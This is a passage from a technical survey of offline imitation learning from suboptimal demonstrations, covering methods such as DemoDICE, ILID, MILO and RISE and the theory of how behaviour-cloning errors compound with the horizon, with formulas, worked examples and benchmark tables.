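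The average over the learner's pairs still seems to require rollouts. To avoid them, DemoDICE searches over occupancy measures ρ instead of policies. A valid occupancy measure obeys a conservation rule, because the learner can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere else:

Σₐ ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) · p₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s|s̃,ã) · ρ(s̃,ã)

where p₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states and the second sum runs over all previous pairs (s̃,ã). The standard way to handle such a constraint is to attach a multiplier ν(s) to each state's rule and add the rules to the objective. After collecting terms, the objective becomes

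(1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀)] + E_ρ[A(s,a)] − (1 + α) · KL(ρ ‖ ρ_U)

with A(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ν(s′)] − ν(s)

The multiplier ν plays the part of a value function, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the value of its state would suggest. For a given ν, setting the derivative with respect to ρ(s,a) to zero gives the best ratio of ρ to the data:

w(s,a) = ρ(s,a) / ρ_U(s,a) ∝ exp(A(s,a) / (1 + α))

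Putting this back into the objective leaves a function of ν alone to minimise:

(1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀)] + (1 + α) · log E_U[exp(A(s,a) / (1 + α))]

Both averages now run over recorded data, thanks to the same change of variables that ValueDICE uses. Unlike ValueDICE, DemoDICE doesn't train a policy and a value function against each other. The problem is convex, and Kim and colleagues report that this makes training much more stable. The last step is BC on all the data, with each pair's loss multiplied by its weight:

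L(π) = −E_U[w(s,a) · log π(a|s)]

To see how these weights favour recovery, suppose the data contain two actions equally often in a state off the expert's line. The classifier gives both D = 0.1, so both have a reward of −2.2, but one leads to a state whose value is 3 higher. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.5, that action's weight is exp(2.97/1.5), or about 7.2, times the other's, and the cloned policy picks it 88% of the time. At α = 5, the ratio falls to 1.6 and the policy picks it 62% of the time. As α grows, the weights even out and the method approaches BC on the pooled data.

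*Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* argues that matching the recorded distribution exactly is too conservative when most of the data are bad, and proposes a looser constraint.

### The classifier has to generalise

If the reward came from a table of counts, every pair missing from the demonstrations would have a reward of minus infinity and a weight of zero. Li and colleagues' own method, weighted BC with the union dataset (WBCU), uses the ratio ρ_E/ρ_U directly as the weight. They prove the corresponding result, that WBCU with a table as the classifier learns exactly the same policy as BC on the demonstrations. The extra data therefore helps only if the classifier can recognise expert-like pairs that the demonstrations lack.

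They also prove that a smoother classifier can do this if a linear boundary separates the good pairs from the bad ones with enough margin. In their experiments, WBCU needed a gradient penalty on the classifier to work well, and DemoDICE showed a similar pattern. WBCU did well on both the replay-buffer data and the noisy copies, while DemoDICE and the DWBC method each did well on only one. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) also adds a regulariser to the classifier, because the classifier often fails to learn properly early in training or when data are scarce.

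*Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) introduces discriminator-weighted BC (DWBC) to avoid learning a reward and then running offline reinforcement learning. DWBC trains a discriminator and the policy together, and the discriminator also receives the policy's log-probability of the recorded action, log π(a|s). A supplementary state-action pair with discriminator output d gets a weight of 1/(1 − d), which is 1.1 at d = 0.1 and 10 at d = 0.9.

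DWBC's discriminator treats the supplementary data as an unlabelled mixture and subtracts the contribution that expert pairs should make to it, because an ordinary classifier would learn to reject all of these data, including the good parts. But DWBC's weights depend only on how expert-like a pair looks, whereas DemoDICE's advantage also includes the value of the next state.

SMODICE, from *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022), uses a classifier that compares only states, and the supplementary recordings supply the actions. As *CEIL* (2023) describes it, SMODICE derives a reward from this classifier and learns a value function from that reward, while a second term keeps the policy close to the recorded state-action pairs. The expert's data can therefore lack actions, come from an expert with different dynamics, or consist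 only of examples of the desired result. DemoDICE can't handle these cases because it needs the expert's actions.

### How bad is the "suboptimal" data?

Benchmarks for these methods often mix expert recordings into the supplementary data. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) lists the mixtures it reuses from earlier work. On locomotion tasks, a typical one combines a million transitions from a random or mediocre policy with 200 expert recordings of 1,000 steps each, so a sixth of this "suboptimal" dataset is expert data. A harder version has 30 expert recordings, about 3% of the total, and the hardest has none. A method can do well on the first mixture just by finding the expert recordings, without learning anything from the random or mediocre transitions.

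Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, tested DemoDICE with less expert data, giving it one labelled demonstration on simulated robots with modified bodies. For Ant and HalfCheetah, the supplementary data held one more expert recording and 100 random ones. DemoDICE scored 3,922 on Ant but −2 on HalfCheetah, so whether a single expert recording hidden among random ones is enough can vary by task.

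AdaptDICE also uses recordings of a different robot and learns to translate between the two robots. This raised the HalfCheetah score to 4,171, with a standard deviation of 2,659 over five seeds, and slightly lowered the Ant score. With five times as much supplementary data, AdaptDICE reached 10,106 on HalfCheetah. With four more labelled demonstrations instead, it reached 9,296. But the larger supplementary dataset also contained five hidden expert recordings instead of one, so the gain may not come from the random data.

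### Keeping actions that lead back to the expert

The demonstrations contain nothing like the action of steering the kart off the grass, because the expert was never on the grass. DWBC and WBCU therefore have little basis for weighting that action above one that drives further away. Yue and colleagues judge actions by where they lead. A recorded action is worth copying if it takes the learner to a state that the expert visited, because the demonstrations show what to do from there.

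Their method, ILID, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on states alone to distinguish the demonstrations from the full dataset.
2. Find the states in the supplementary recordings that the classifier considers expert-like.
3. Keep up to K of the state-action pairs that came just before each of these states.
4. Train BC on the demonstrations and the kept pairs, but ignore a kept pair if its own state is already expert-like.

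Without the exception in step 4, the kept data would include wrong actions in the expert's states, which is the same problem pooled BC has. When Yue and colleagues removed the exception, training became unstable and ineffective. Raising K improved results up to a point, after which they levelled off. In practice, ILID also uses the ratio ρ_E/ρ_U to give extra weight to expert-like pairs from the supplementary data.

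The theory behind ILID covers a simple case in which the environment is deterministic and the supplementary data show how to get, in one step, from unfamiliar starting states to states where a demonstration starts. With n_E demonstrations and n_S such transitions, the policy loses at most

|S|H / (e(n_E + n_S)) + (Δ + 1) · √(|S| / (e · n_E))

where |S| is the number of states, H the horizon, e ≈ 2.72, and Δ the largest difference in the expert's return between two starting states. Enough supplementary data make the first term vanish. Yue and colleagues emphasise that the second term doesn't depend on the horizon, unlike the loss of BC. That is true only if Δ stays small, and in a task where a bad start costs the expert something at every step, Δ grows with H too. In a random environment, the selection rule would also keep actions that led back to the expert's states by luck.

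Yue and colleagues tested ILID on 21 tasks, each with 1,000 low-quality recordings. The table shows scores averaged over three seeds, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. ISWBC uses the same weights as WBCU.

| Task (number of demonstrations) | BC, demonstrations | BC, all data | DWBC | ISWBC | ILID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, walking (1) | −15.6 | 31.4 | 23.4 | 27.1 | 62.7 |
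| Hopper (1) | 16.7 | 7.7 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| Robot hand turning a pen (10) | 40.0 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 31.8 | 75.1 |
| Ant in a large maze (1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 39.8 |
| Robot arm lifting a block, from images (25) | 48.5 | 28.9 | 46.6 | 56.9 | 90.4 |

ILID came first on every task except Hopper, though most of its scores are well below the expert's. The maze most clearly shows why ILID's approach is useful, because a single demonstration covers one route and the learner has to find its way back whenever it leaves that route.

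Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the supplementary recordings never reach a state that the expert visited. It also doesn't account for how a recording reaches such a state, so one in which the kart hits a barrier and bounces back onto the track would pass the test.

*Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) extends the search across recordings. Its method first keeps the steps that lead directly to expert-like states. The states where those steps began then become targets, and the search repeats. If one driver's recording leads from the grass to the kerb and another's from the kerb to the expert's line, the method can join them, even though neither covers the whole route. It compares states using a representation learned by predicting how they change over several steps. Later rounds get less weight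 because each one moves further from the demonstrations.

### Practising in a learned model

These methods still copy recorded actions. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021) instead use the supplementary data mainly to learn how the environment responds (*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*). Their method, MILO (model-based imitation learning from offline data), fits a model P̂ of the transition rule and then runs adversarial imitation inside it, so the learner can take any number of simulated steps without acting in the real environment.

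A policy trained this way can exploit mistakes in the model. If P̂ wrongly predicts that a kart on the grass snaps back onto the track, the learner will happily drive over the grass. MILO therefore adds a penalty b(s,a) wherever the model is unreliable, and solves

min over π, max over f of { E_{π,P̂}[f(s,a) + b(s,a)] − E_E[f(s,a)] }

The cost function f acts as the discriminator. Training raises f on the learner's simulated pairs and lowers it on the expert's, while the policy is trained to reduce this gap and avoid the penalty. In the theory, the penalty is b(s,a) = H · min(σ(s,a), 2), where σ is an upper bound on the model's prediction error for that pair. For a tabular model, σ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the pair appears in the data. In practice, MILO trains four neural networks as models and uses their largest disagreement as the penalty.

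If the learner's and the expert's performance is measured in total cost, the learner's extra cost is, with high probability, at most

8H² · E_E[min(σ(s,a), 1)] + 2H · √(log(2|F|/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of demonstrated pairs, |F| the number of cost functions that f can choose from, and 2δ the probability that the bound fails. The first term is the price of an imperfect model and the second the price of having few demonstrations. The average in the first term runs only over the expert's pairs, so the model can be hopeless everywhere else. This works because the expert's own policy is one of the candidates in the minimisation. If the data cover what the expert does, that policy incurs hardly any penalty, and a policy that wanders into unknown territory looks worse.

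### What the data have to cover

For a finite number of states and actions, Chang and colleagues express the coverage condition with a single number:

C = max over (s,a) of ρ_E(s,a) / ρ_S(s,a)

where ρ_S is the distribution of the supplementary data. C has to be finite, which means that every pair the expert produces must also occur in the supplementary data. Nothing else has to occur in them. The first term of the bound grows in proportion to √(C/m), apart from a smaller term, where m is the number of supplementary transitions. If the expert's most neglected action is a hundred times rarer in one dataset than in another, the first dataset needs about a hundred times as many transitions for the same guarantee. For continuous states, a weaker condition is enough, which compares the two datasets direction by direction in a space of features.

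This condition is the opposite of what pooled BC needs. Recordings of various actions in the expert's states give BC wrong labels, but they provide the data that MILO's model needs. ILID requires only that some recordings reach the expert's states, whatever actions they contain.

MILO's main test was a simulated humanoid. The learner got 100 state-action pairs, drawn at random from 100 expert recordings, and a million transitions from a policy whose average return was 1,505, about 46% of the expert's 3,248. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, so the 100 pairs equaled a fifth of a full-length episode. MILO reached 88% of the expert's return, averaged over five seeds. BC failed completely when trained on the 100 pairs alone. It scored better when trained on the pairs and the million transitions together, but still couldn't imitate the expert. Chang and colleagues explain that BC can't distinguish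 the expert's samples from the rest, which outnumbered them 10,000 to one.

Chang and colleagues used scattered pairs to make the test hard for BC, which can learn these tasks from a single complete recording. The comparison therefore shows MILO's advantage when demonstrations are extremely scarce. They also chose the strength of the penalty separately for each task, from one ten-millionth to one two-thousandth.

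To test the effect of coverage, they collected new supplementary data from weaker policies. The table gives MILO's return as a fraction of the expert's:

| Task | Original policy | Policy about half as good | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

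Performance drops as the data get worse, but the size of the drop varies widely between tasks. Halving the quality of the policy that collected the data made no difference on Ant but ruined the result on HalfCheetah. A policy's return is only a proxy for coverage, since a mediocre policy may or may not visit the state-action pairs that the expert visits. Computing C for a real dataset requires knowing how often the expert visits each pair.

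Learning a model is also difficult when the states are images. Chang and colleagues left image-based control for future work. MLIRL, a later model-based method, scored 0 on all seven image tasks in Yue and colleagues' comparison.

### Joining recordings with a critic

Huang and colleagues apply SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0 to fixed data. In principle, the critic can then find paths that lead through several recordings back to the demonstrations. The method needs no hand-designed reward or learned model.

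In practice, this worked badly at first. Two recordings of a robot arm almost never pass through exactly the same state, so the paths rarely connect. The critic still worked fairly well, because its estimates were accurate for actions close to the recorded ones. The policy was the weak point. The learning algorithm, IDQL, clones the recorded actions, samples several candidates from the clone and carries out the one the critic scores highest. The clone had memorised the data so closely that the candidates often did not include the best action.

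Their method, RISE, makes the clone less precise. It penalises large weights in the policy network, so that similar states get similar actions, and it copies actions between states that look alike to a pretrained vision model. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Task | Extra data | BC, demonstrations | BC, all data | ILID | IDQL | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square peg, simulated | Play | 18.7 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 19.6 | 50.7 |
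| Square peg, simulated | Failed attempts | 8.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 41.3 | 56.0 |
| Threading, simulated | Play | 17.3 | 0.0 | 20.3 | 9.8 | 22.7 |
| Lampshade, real robot | Play | 17.5 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 10.0 | 82.5 |
| Table leg, real robot | Failed attempts | 25.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

RISE came first in all eleven set-ups, but its lead was small on threading, which demands precision. That fits Huang and colleagues' caveat that blurring the policy helps only where the exact movement doesn't matter, and that someone has to know where that is. They also found cases where the extra data and the demonstrations didn't overlap even after blurring.

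### Data without an expert label

All these methods need someone to mark which recordings come from the expert. *SynIL* (Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues, 2026) is meant to work without these labels. It draws on a finding from neuroscience that skilled movements are more coordinated, so that a few patterns account for most of the motion of many joints. SynIL cuts the recordings into short segments and measures how well a few such patterns reproduce each one. It also adds a term for the amount of movement, because standing still would otherwise count as perfectly coordinated.

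A neural network then learns a reward for each step, so that the rewards in a segment add up to the segment's score. IQL, an offline reinforcement learning method, trains a policy on these rewards. It clones the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))). DemoDICE's weights have the same form, with 1/(1 + α) in place of β.

Tanaka and colleagues compared SynIL with BC on all the data and with IQL trained on task rewards. The locomotion rows give scores on a scale where the expert is at about 100, and the robot-arm rows give success rates in percent:

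| Dataset | BC | SynIL | IQL with task rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 54.4 | 46.6 | 54.4 |
| Hopper, replay buffer | 14.4 | 99.9 | 66.5 |
| Walker, replay buffer | 15.5 | 74.5 | 69.5 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 60.9 | 90.9 | 87.0 |
| Arm moving a can, six human operators | 56.7 | 94.0 | 67.3 |
| Arm placing a square nut, six human operators | 24.0 | 49.3 | 16.7 |

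SynIL gains most on data of mixed quality, where it can choose between better and worse behavior. It did worse than BC on data from a single mediocre Hopper policy. Its lead over IQL on the arm tasks comes partly from having rewards at every step, while IQL received a reward only at the end of a successful attempt. The study doesn't include DemoDICE, DWBC or ILID, so it can't show how much performance is lost by not marking the expert's recordings.

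Coordination also doesn't always indicate skill. Tanaka and colleagues point out that a robot can repeat a failure with perfect coordination, and that a successful recovery may look messy. They also set the weight of the movement term by hand to get the highest correlation with the true reward, so their tests used some reward information. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026), by contrast, requires more labelling, using descriptions in words that can convey more about a recorded action than a single number.

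## What does giving up interaction cost in theory?

Suppose a learner earns one point for every step it gets right, has a 1% chance of erring at each step, and earns nothing more after its first error. Over 10 steps, it loses about 0.5 of 10 points on average. Over 100 steps, it loses about 37 of 100. Making the episode ten times as long makes the loss about 70 times as large, because a longer episode offers more chances to make a first error and leaves more points to lose after it. If the learner lost only the point for each step it got wrong, it would lose an average of 1 point over 100 steps.

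With an error probability of ε per step and a horizon of H steps, the expected loss in the first case is

ε · H + ε(1 − ε) · (H − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1) · 1

Each term is the probability that the first error comes at a given step, multiplied by the number of points that remain. The sum is at most εH², and about half that when ε is small and episodes are short. The classic error bound for behaviour cloning (BC) contains the same H².

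Interaction might remove this factor in two ways. An expert can label the states that the learner reaches, or the learner can take steps in the environment to see where its actions lead. The two methods use different resources, and theorists have reached different conclusions about them.

### Asking the expert or knowing the dynamics

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) asks whether the H² factor is a weakness of BC or inherent in the problem. It studies problems with a finite number |S| of states and rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The policy is a table with a separate entry for each state at each time step, so the expert may act differently in the same state at step 3 and at step 30.

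BC trained on N complete demonstrations copies the expert in every state they contain, so it can go wrong only in a state they lack. If the expert visits a state with probability p at a given step, all N demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that the expert visits a state the demonstrations lack is then p(1 − p)^N for each state. This is at most 1/(eN), with e ≈ 2.72, because the states most likely to be missing are those the expert rarely visits. Summing over all states gives a chance of at most |S|/(eN) per step, or 1.8% with 50 states and 1,000 demonstrations. Multiplying by H² gives an expected loss of at most about |S|H²/N.

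For an expert who never varies their action in a given state and step, the guarantees are as follows, leaving out constants:

- demonstrations only: |S|H²/N
- an expert who answers queries during N episodes: |S|H²/N
- demonstrations and a known transition rule: |S|H^(3/2)/N or H√(|S|/N), whichever is smaller

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no method without knowledge of the dynamics can beat |S|H²/N in every problem, even if it can query the expert. Knowing the dynamics does improve the worst case. If episodes become twice as long, a learner without the dynamics needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the same guaranteed loss. A learner that knows the dynamics needs only about 2.8 times as many, provided it already has more than about |S|H demonstrations, which makes the first of its two bounds the smaller one.

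Queries don't help here because some states remain unvisited after the learner's N episodes. In those states it knows neither the expert's action nor where any action leads, and in the worst-case problem a wrong guess has lasting consequences. A learner that knows the dynamics can at least work out how to recover.

MIMIC-MD, the method that achieves this, splits the demonstrations in half. It copies the expert in every state in the first half. From the second half, it estimates how often the expert reaches each state-action pair after leaving those states. It then chooses its remaining actions so that its own frequencies, computed from the transition rule, match these estimates. The gain comes from having to match frequencies only in the small share of episodes that leave the states it copies.

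Rajaraman and colleagues suspect that ordinary occupancy matching can't achieve the same rate, because it may deviate from the expert even in states where the demonstrations show the right action. MIMIC-MD requires an optimisation that is generally intractable for long episodes, though an approximate solution is enough. When the expert acts at random, Rajaraman and colleagues found no better guarantee from knowing the dynamics. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) extends the H^(3/2)/N rate beyond the tabular setting to deterministic experts who choose actions by a linear rule over known features.

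In practice, a learner can acquire the dynamics by taking environment steps without asking the expert anything. The query setting also includes environment steps, but only N episodes of them, while the known-dynamics result in effect assumes an unlimited supply. MIMIC-MD tolerates an approximate transition rule at the price of some additional error, so a good simulator or a large log of other people's data could play the same role. (MILO's bound makes the price of such a learned model explicit.)

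None of this determines how many environment steps a learner needs. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that the known lower bounds for tabular problems and general policy classes count demonstrations, not interaction. The convergence proof for a replay buffer instead assumes unlimited demonstrations and counts the learner's rollouts.

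### When the learner can recover from a mistake

The worst case is too pessimistic for many tasks. A kart that brushes the grass can usually return to the track, and an expert can show it how. Foster and colleagues measure this with a recoverability parameter:

μ = max over s, a and time step of { Q^E(s,a_E) − Q^E(s,a) }

Here a_E is the expert's action and Q^E is the expert's value function, so μ is the largest possible loss of reward from one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately. In the opening example, over 100 steps, μ is 100 if the first error ends all reward and 1 if each error loses one point.

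For a deterministic expert whose policy belongs to a finite set Π of candidates, DAgger's loss is at most about

μH · log|Π| / N

where N is the number of episodes in which the expert labels the learner's states. If the expert labels every step, this means NH expert queries and NH environment steps. When μ is a small constant, the loss grows in proportion to H. When μ is close to H, the bound contains H² again, which is consistent with the result that queries don't help in the worst case.

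The bound also depends on the size of Π. A larger set is more likely to include the expert's policy, but it makes that policy harder to identify from the data. Theorists extend the result to neural networks, which have infinitely many parameter settings, by counting only policies that differ noticeably from one another.

The bound for BC contained H² even when μ was small, but it came from analysing BC as a classifier and counting its wrong actions. Queries seemed to have a clear advantage because DAgger's bound was compared with this one.

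### A linear bound without interaction

Foster and colleagues analyse BC with the loss that most practitioners already use, the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, or log loss for short. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to Π, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, BC loses at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / N

where R is the largest possible total reward in an episode. With rewards of up to 1 per step, R is at most H, so the loss grows linearly with the horizon for a fixed Π. If R doesn't grow with H, for instance because the only reward is one point for finishing, the bound doesn't depend on the horizon at all. With 1,000 candidate policies, about 8,500 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 1% of R with 95% confidence.

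The proof uses the probability q that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. The learner loses no reward in an episode without a disagreement and at most R in an episode with one, so its expected loss is at most R · q. The value of q is the same on the expert's episodes as on the learner's, because the two visit the same states with the same probabilities until they first disagree. Minimising log loss over complete demonstrations finds the policy that makes the demonstrated action sequences most likely, so standard results about maximum likelihood limit q to about log|Π|/N, without a factor of H.

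This is consistent with the opening example. Over 10 steps, a learner with a 1% error rate makes at least one error in 9.6% of its episodes. If it trains on the same number of demonstrations with 100 steps each and q stays at 9.6%, its error rate per step must be about 0.1%, and it loses about 4.9 of 100 points instead of 37. Longer demonstrations contain more labels, which can make the learner more accurate at each step.

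That argument needs parameter sharing, meaning that the learner uses the same parameters at every time step, as a neural network normally does. The tables that Rajaraman and colleagues studied have separate entries for each step, so a longer episode means more entries to learn. log|Π| then grows with H, and the bound for BC becomes quadratic in H again. DAgger can do better in this case because it replaces the factor R with μ.

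Foster and colleagues prove that when parameters are shared, no online or offline method can improve on the linear rate for every set of policies. Their example has two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Any method loses at least a constant times H/N on it, even though μ is only 1. Knowing the dynamics doesn't change this, because the difficulty is finding out which policy the expert follows.

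In experiments on the simulated robot Walker2d and the video game BeamRider, longer episodes did not noticeably increase BC's loss when rewards were rescaled to keep the expert's average return constant. The loss did increase with length in a task about closing brackets in the right order, which Foster and colleagues attribute to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences. In all of these tests, the learner's network had the same architecture as the expert's, so it could in principle represent the expert exactly, which is not guaranteed when the expert is human.

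### What the linear bound leaves out

If no policy in Π matches the expert, more demonstrations can't remove all the errors. Suppose the best available policy disagrees with the expert in 1% of the expert's states. BC's loss can then be on the order of 0.01 · RH, which is quadratic in the horizon when R = H. The 37-point loss in the opening example is possible again, however many demonstrations there are. Foster and colleagues obtain a bound without the extra H, but under a stricter measure of how far Π is from the expert.

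Stochastic experts are also harder to imitate. With shared parameters and rewards of up to 1 per step, the bound becomes about H√(log|Π|/N), so matching the expert to a fixed accuracy requires a number of demonstrations proportional to H². Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert doesn't remove this H² in the worst case. A number proportional to H is enough if no single action raises or lowers the expected return by more than a small constant.

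Noisy data is a separate difficulty. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies how to recover an expert's policy when some of the expert's actions are corrupted. If each action has a 10% chance of corruption, fewer than 3 in 100,000 demonstrations of 100 steps contain no corrupted action. The paper proves that every offline method has an exponential dependence on the horizon in the worst case. It argues instead for on-policy distillation, in which the expert gives feedback on the learner's own rollouts.

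Even with a clean expert, queries can help in particular problems. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule, but a simple second action can correct any mistake. An offline learner has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger only has to learn the correction. In another example, the expert never visits a state where its answer would reveal its entire policy. A learner that deliberately goes to this state and queries the expert there needs only a few episodes, but BC and DAgger never benefit from it. This learner needs both budgets, because it must take environment steps to reach the state before the query is useful. Foster and colleagues call both constructions somewhat contrived.

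### Continuous actions

The analysis of log loss requires the learner to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time. This is realistic for words or button presses but not for a steering wheel. If the expert steers 0.3000 and the learner 0.3001, they disagree, and this will happen at almost every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can learn a smooth function to within about 1/n from n exact samples and still have no chance of reproducing its values exactly. Then q is 1, and the bound R · q is useless.

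Simchowitz and colleagues study a stable system, where one might expect small differences to have small effects. They assume a strong form of stability, in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially over time, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the demonstrations contain no noise.

Even so, they prove that in some problems a learner's loss when it acts is at least about 1.05^H times the error that supervised learning can achieve on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. When H is 100 steps, this factor is about 130. The result applies to BC, offline reinforcement learning and inverse methods that take no environment steps, even if the learner knows the cost function. The only restriction is that the final policy must be smooth, depend only on the current state, and add the same kind of noise, if any,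 in every state.

### Why a stable system can become unstable

The proof centers on two systems, A and B, each with two state variables, x and y. In the relevant demonstrations, x is always 0, and the recordings from both systems look identical. The recordings show how the expert reacts to y but not to x. The learner isn't told which system it will control.

Suppose that the learner copies the reaction to y exactly and reacts to a deviation in x with an action of a · x. For one choice of the constants in the proof, each step then multiplies the deviation by

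- 1.5 + a in system A
- a − 0.875 in system B

A deviation shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. This requires a to be between −2.5 and −0.5 in system A and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system B, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise is about −0.31, which increases the deviation by 19% per step, or about 31-fold over 20 steps.

A learner that did nothing would let both systems return to rest, but it would ignore how the expert reacts to y. In the full construction, the learner must also learn a curved function from limited data, and its unavoidable error on that function causes the initial deviation in x.

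A learner that knew the dynamics could choose a reaction that suits the actual system. This agrees with the tabular result that knowing the dynamics reduces compounding errors, though the method may again be impractical. Matching occupancy measures offline, as ValueDICE does, doesn't help because the learner still has no information about undemonstrated states. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open how much environment interaction would help with continuous actions.

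### Action chunks, diffusion policies and well-spread data

Many recent robot policies don't meet the restriction in this theorem because they use action chunking. They predict several actions at once and carry them out without observing the states in between. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual argument that long chunks help because fewer decisions leave fewer opportunities for errors to compound. With chunks of eight, an episode of 100 steps needs only 13 decisions. The paper uses HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger, to test whether this is the main benefit of long chunks.

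Chunking has another advantage in the stable systems that Simchowitz and colleagues study. While a chunk runs, the learner doesn't react to its own deviations, so it can't amplify them, and the system's stability makes them shrink. But the learner also can't respond to unexpected events until the chunk ends.

Diffusion policies start from random noise and turn it into an action through a series of small corrections, so the randomness of the action can vary with the state. A simplified example with one variable shows how randomness could help by making a certain failure rare, although larger when it happens. Suppose the correct response to a deviation x is either +1.05x or −1.05x, and the learner doesn't know which. If it tosses a coin to choose at every step, it has an even chance of removing the deviation each time. After five steps, the deviation survives with a probability of only 1/32,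 but in that case it is about 41 times its original size.

In simulations of the difficult stable system, ordinary BC with a squared-error loss accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but those errors didn't build up, and over longer runs random actions did better than all of the learned policies. During training, BC's loss in the actual task grew while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. The researchers designed this system to be hard, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary robots have this problem.

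Rounding actions to a finite set would make exact agreement possible again, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding errors can themselves compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses this approach and tries to control the rounding error.

Better demonstrations can also prevent exponential error growth. If the expert's states are sufficiently spread out around its usual path, the data show how it reacts to small deviations in every direction. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss of ordinary BC then exceeds its training error by a factor that grows only linearly with H, apart from a term for rare states near the edge of the data, provided that the expert stabilises the system and both policies are smooth. In systems that actions can push in every direction, adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording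 can produce such data. The noise exposes the expert to extra risk, but the learner still takes no environment steps.

More elaborate policies are not enough if the system is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for any method that learns only from demonstrations, the loss can then grow as 2^H times the training error, as long as there are enough state variables relative to the horizon H. An error of 0.001 that doubles at each step exceeds 1 after ten steps. This is consistent with the result for well-spread data, because the demonstrations in the proof lack the necessary spread.

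### When the learner can't represent the expert

The discussion so far covers policies that could in principle copy the expert, at least approximately. A small network may be unable to copy a large one even that closely, but it may not need to reproduce every choice to earn the same return. Suppose a kart can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, and the expert picks a side by some obscure rule. The expert's choice is then difficult to predict, even though it is easy to know that both sides are equally good.

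Viano and colleagues therefore ask what happens if a learner can represent the expert's value function Q^E but not its policy. They start from an identity for the difference in return between the expert and a learner with policy π:

J(expert) − J(π) = Σₜ E_π[Q^E(sₜ,a_E) − Q^E(sₜ,a_π)]

The average is over the states the learner reaches at step t, where a_E is the expert's action in a state and a_π is the learner's. Q^E is unknown, but the learner can search for the candidate value function that makes its gap to the expert largest. If the learner does nearly as well as the expert under every candidate, it also does so under the true one.

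Their method, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation learning), learns one time step after another:

1. Run the policy learned for the earlier steps to collect states at the current step.
2. Ask the expert for its action in each of these states.
3. Find the candidate value function under which the expert's actions look best compared with the learner's.
4. Make actions with high values under this function more likely, and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
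5. Average the resulting policies and move on to the next time step.

Steps 3 and 4 need no new data. To come within ε of the expert's return, OVI needs at most on the order of

H⁵R⁴ · log|A| · log|F| / ε⁴

expert queries, up to logarithmic factors, where |A| is the number of actions and F is the set of candidate value functions. The bound on environment steps is H times as large, because the learner has to travel to each state before asking about it. The complexity of the expert's policy doesn't appear in either number.

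With R = H, the number of queries grows as H⁹, so the theorem mainly shows what is possible. The OVI+ variant reuses the expert's answers, which reduces the bound on queries to about H³R² · log|F|/ε² but doesn't reduce the order of the bound on learner rollouts. It suits settings where the expert's time is scarce and simulations are easy to run. On a physical robot, needing fewer queries might matter less.

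### Why demonstrations aren't enough here

Viano and colleagues prove that no offline method can match this guarantee under the same assumption. They construct a family of problems with only two steps and two candidate value functions, where any offline method still needs demonstrations in proportion to the number of states.

The result is worse for methods that compute their policy from value functions alone. In a problem with three states and two steps, they earn at least 0.25 less reward than the expert, even with unlimited demonstrations. Two actions have the same value under the expert's policy because the expert would know what to do after either one, but the expert uses only one of them. Since the learner's policy depends only on the values, it has to give both actions the same probability. Half the time, the learner enters a state that the demonstrations don't cover, and it has no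 information about what to do next. An interactive learner can ask the expert what to do in that state.

Knowing the reward function would not solve the problem. Viano and colleagues construct another two-step example in which every candidate problem has the same known reward, and even an interactive learner needs a number of episodes proportional to the number of states. The reward identifies which states are good but not which actions lead to them, while the expert's value function identifies both.

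### Shrinking the learner's network

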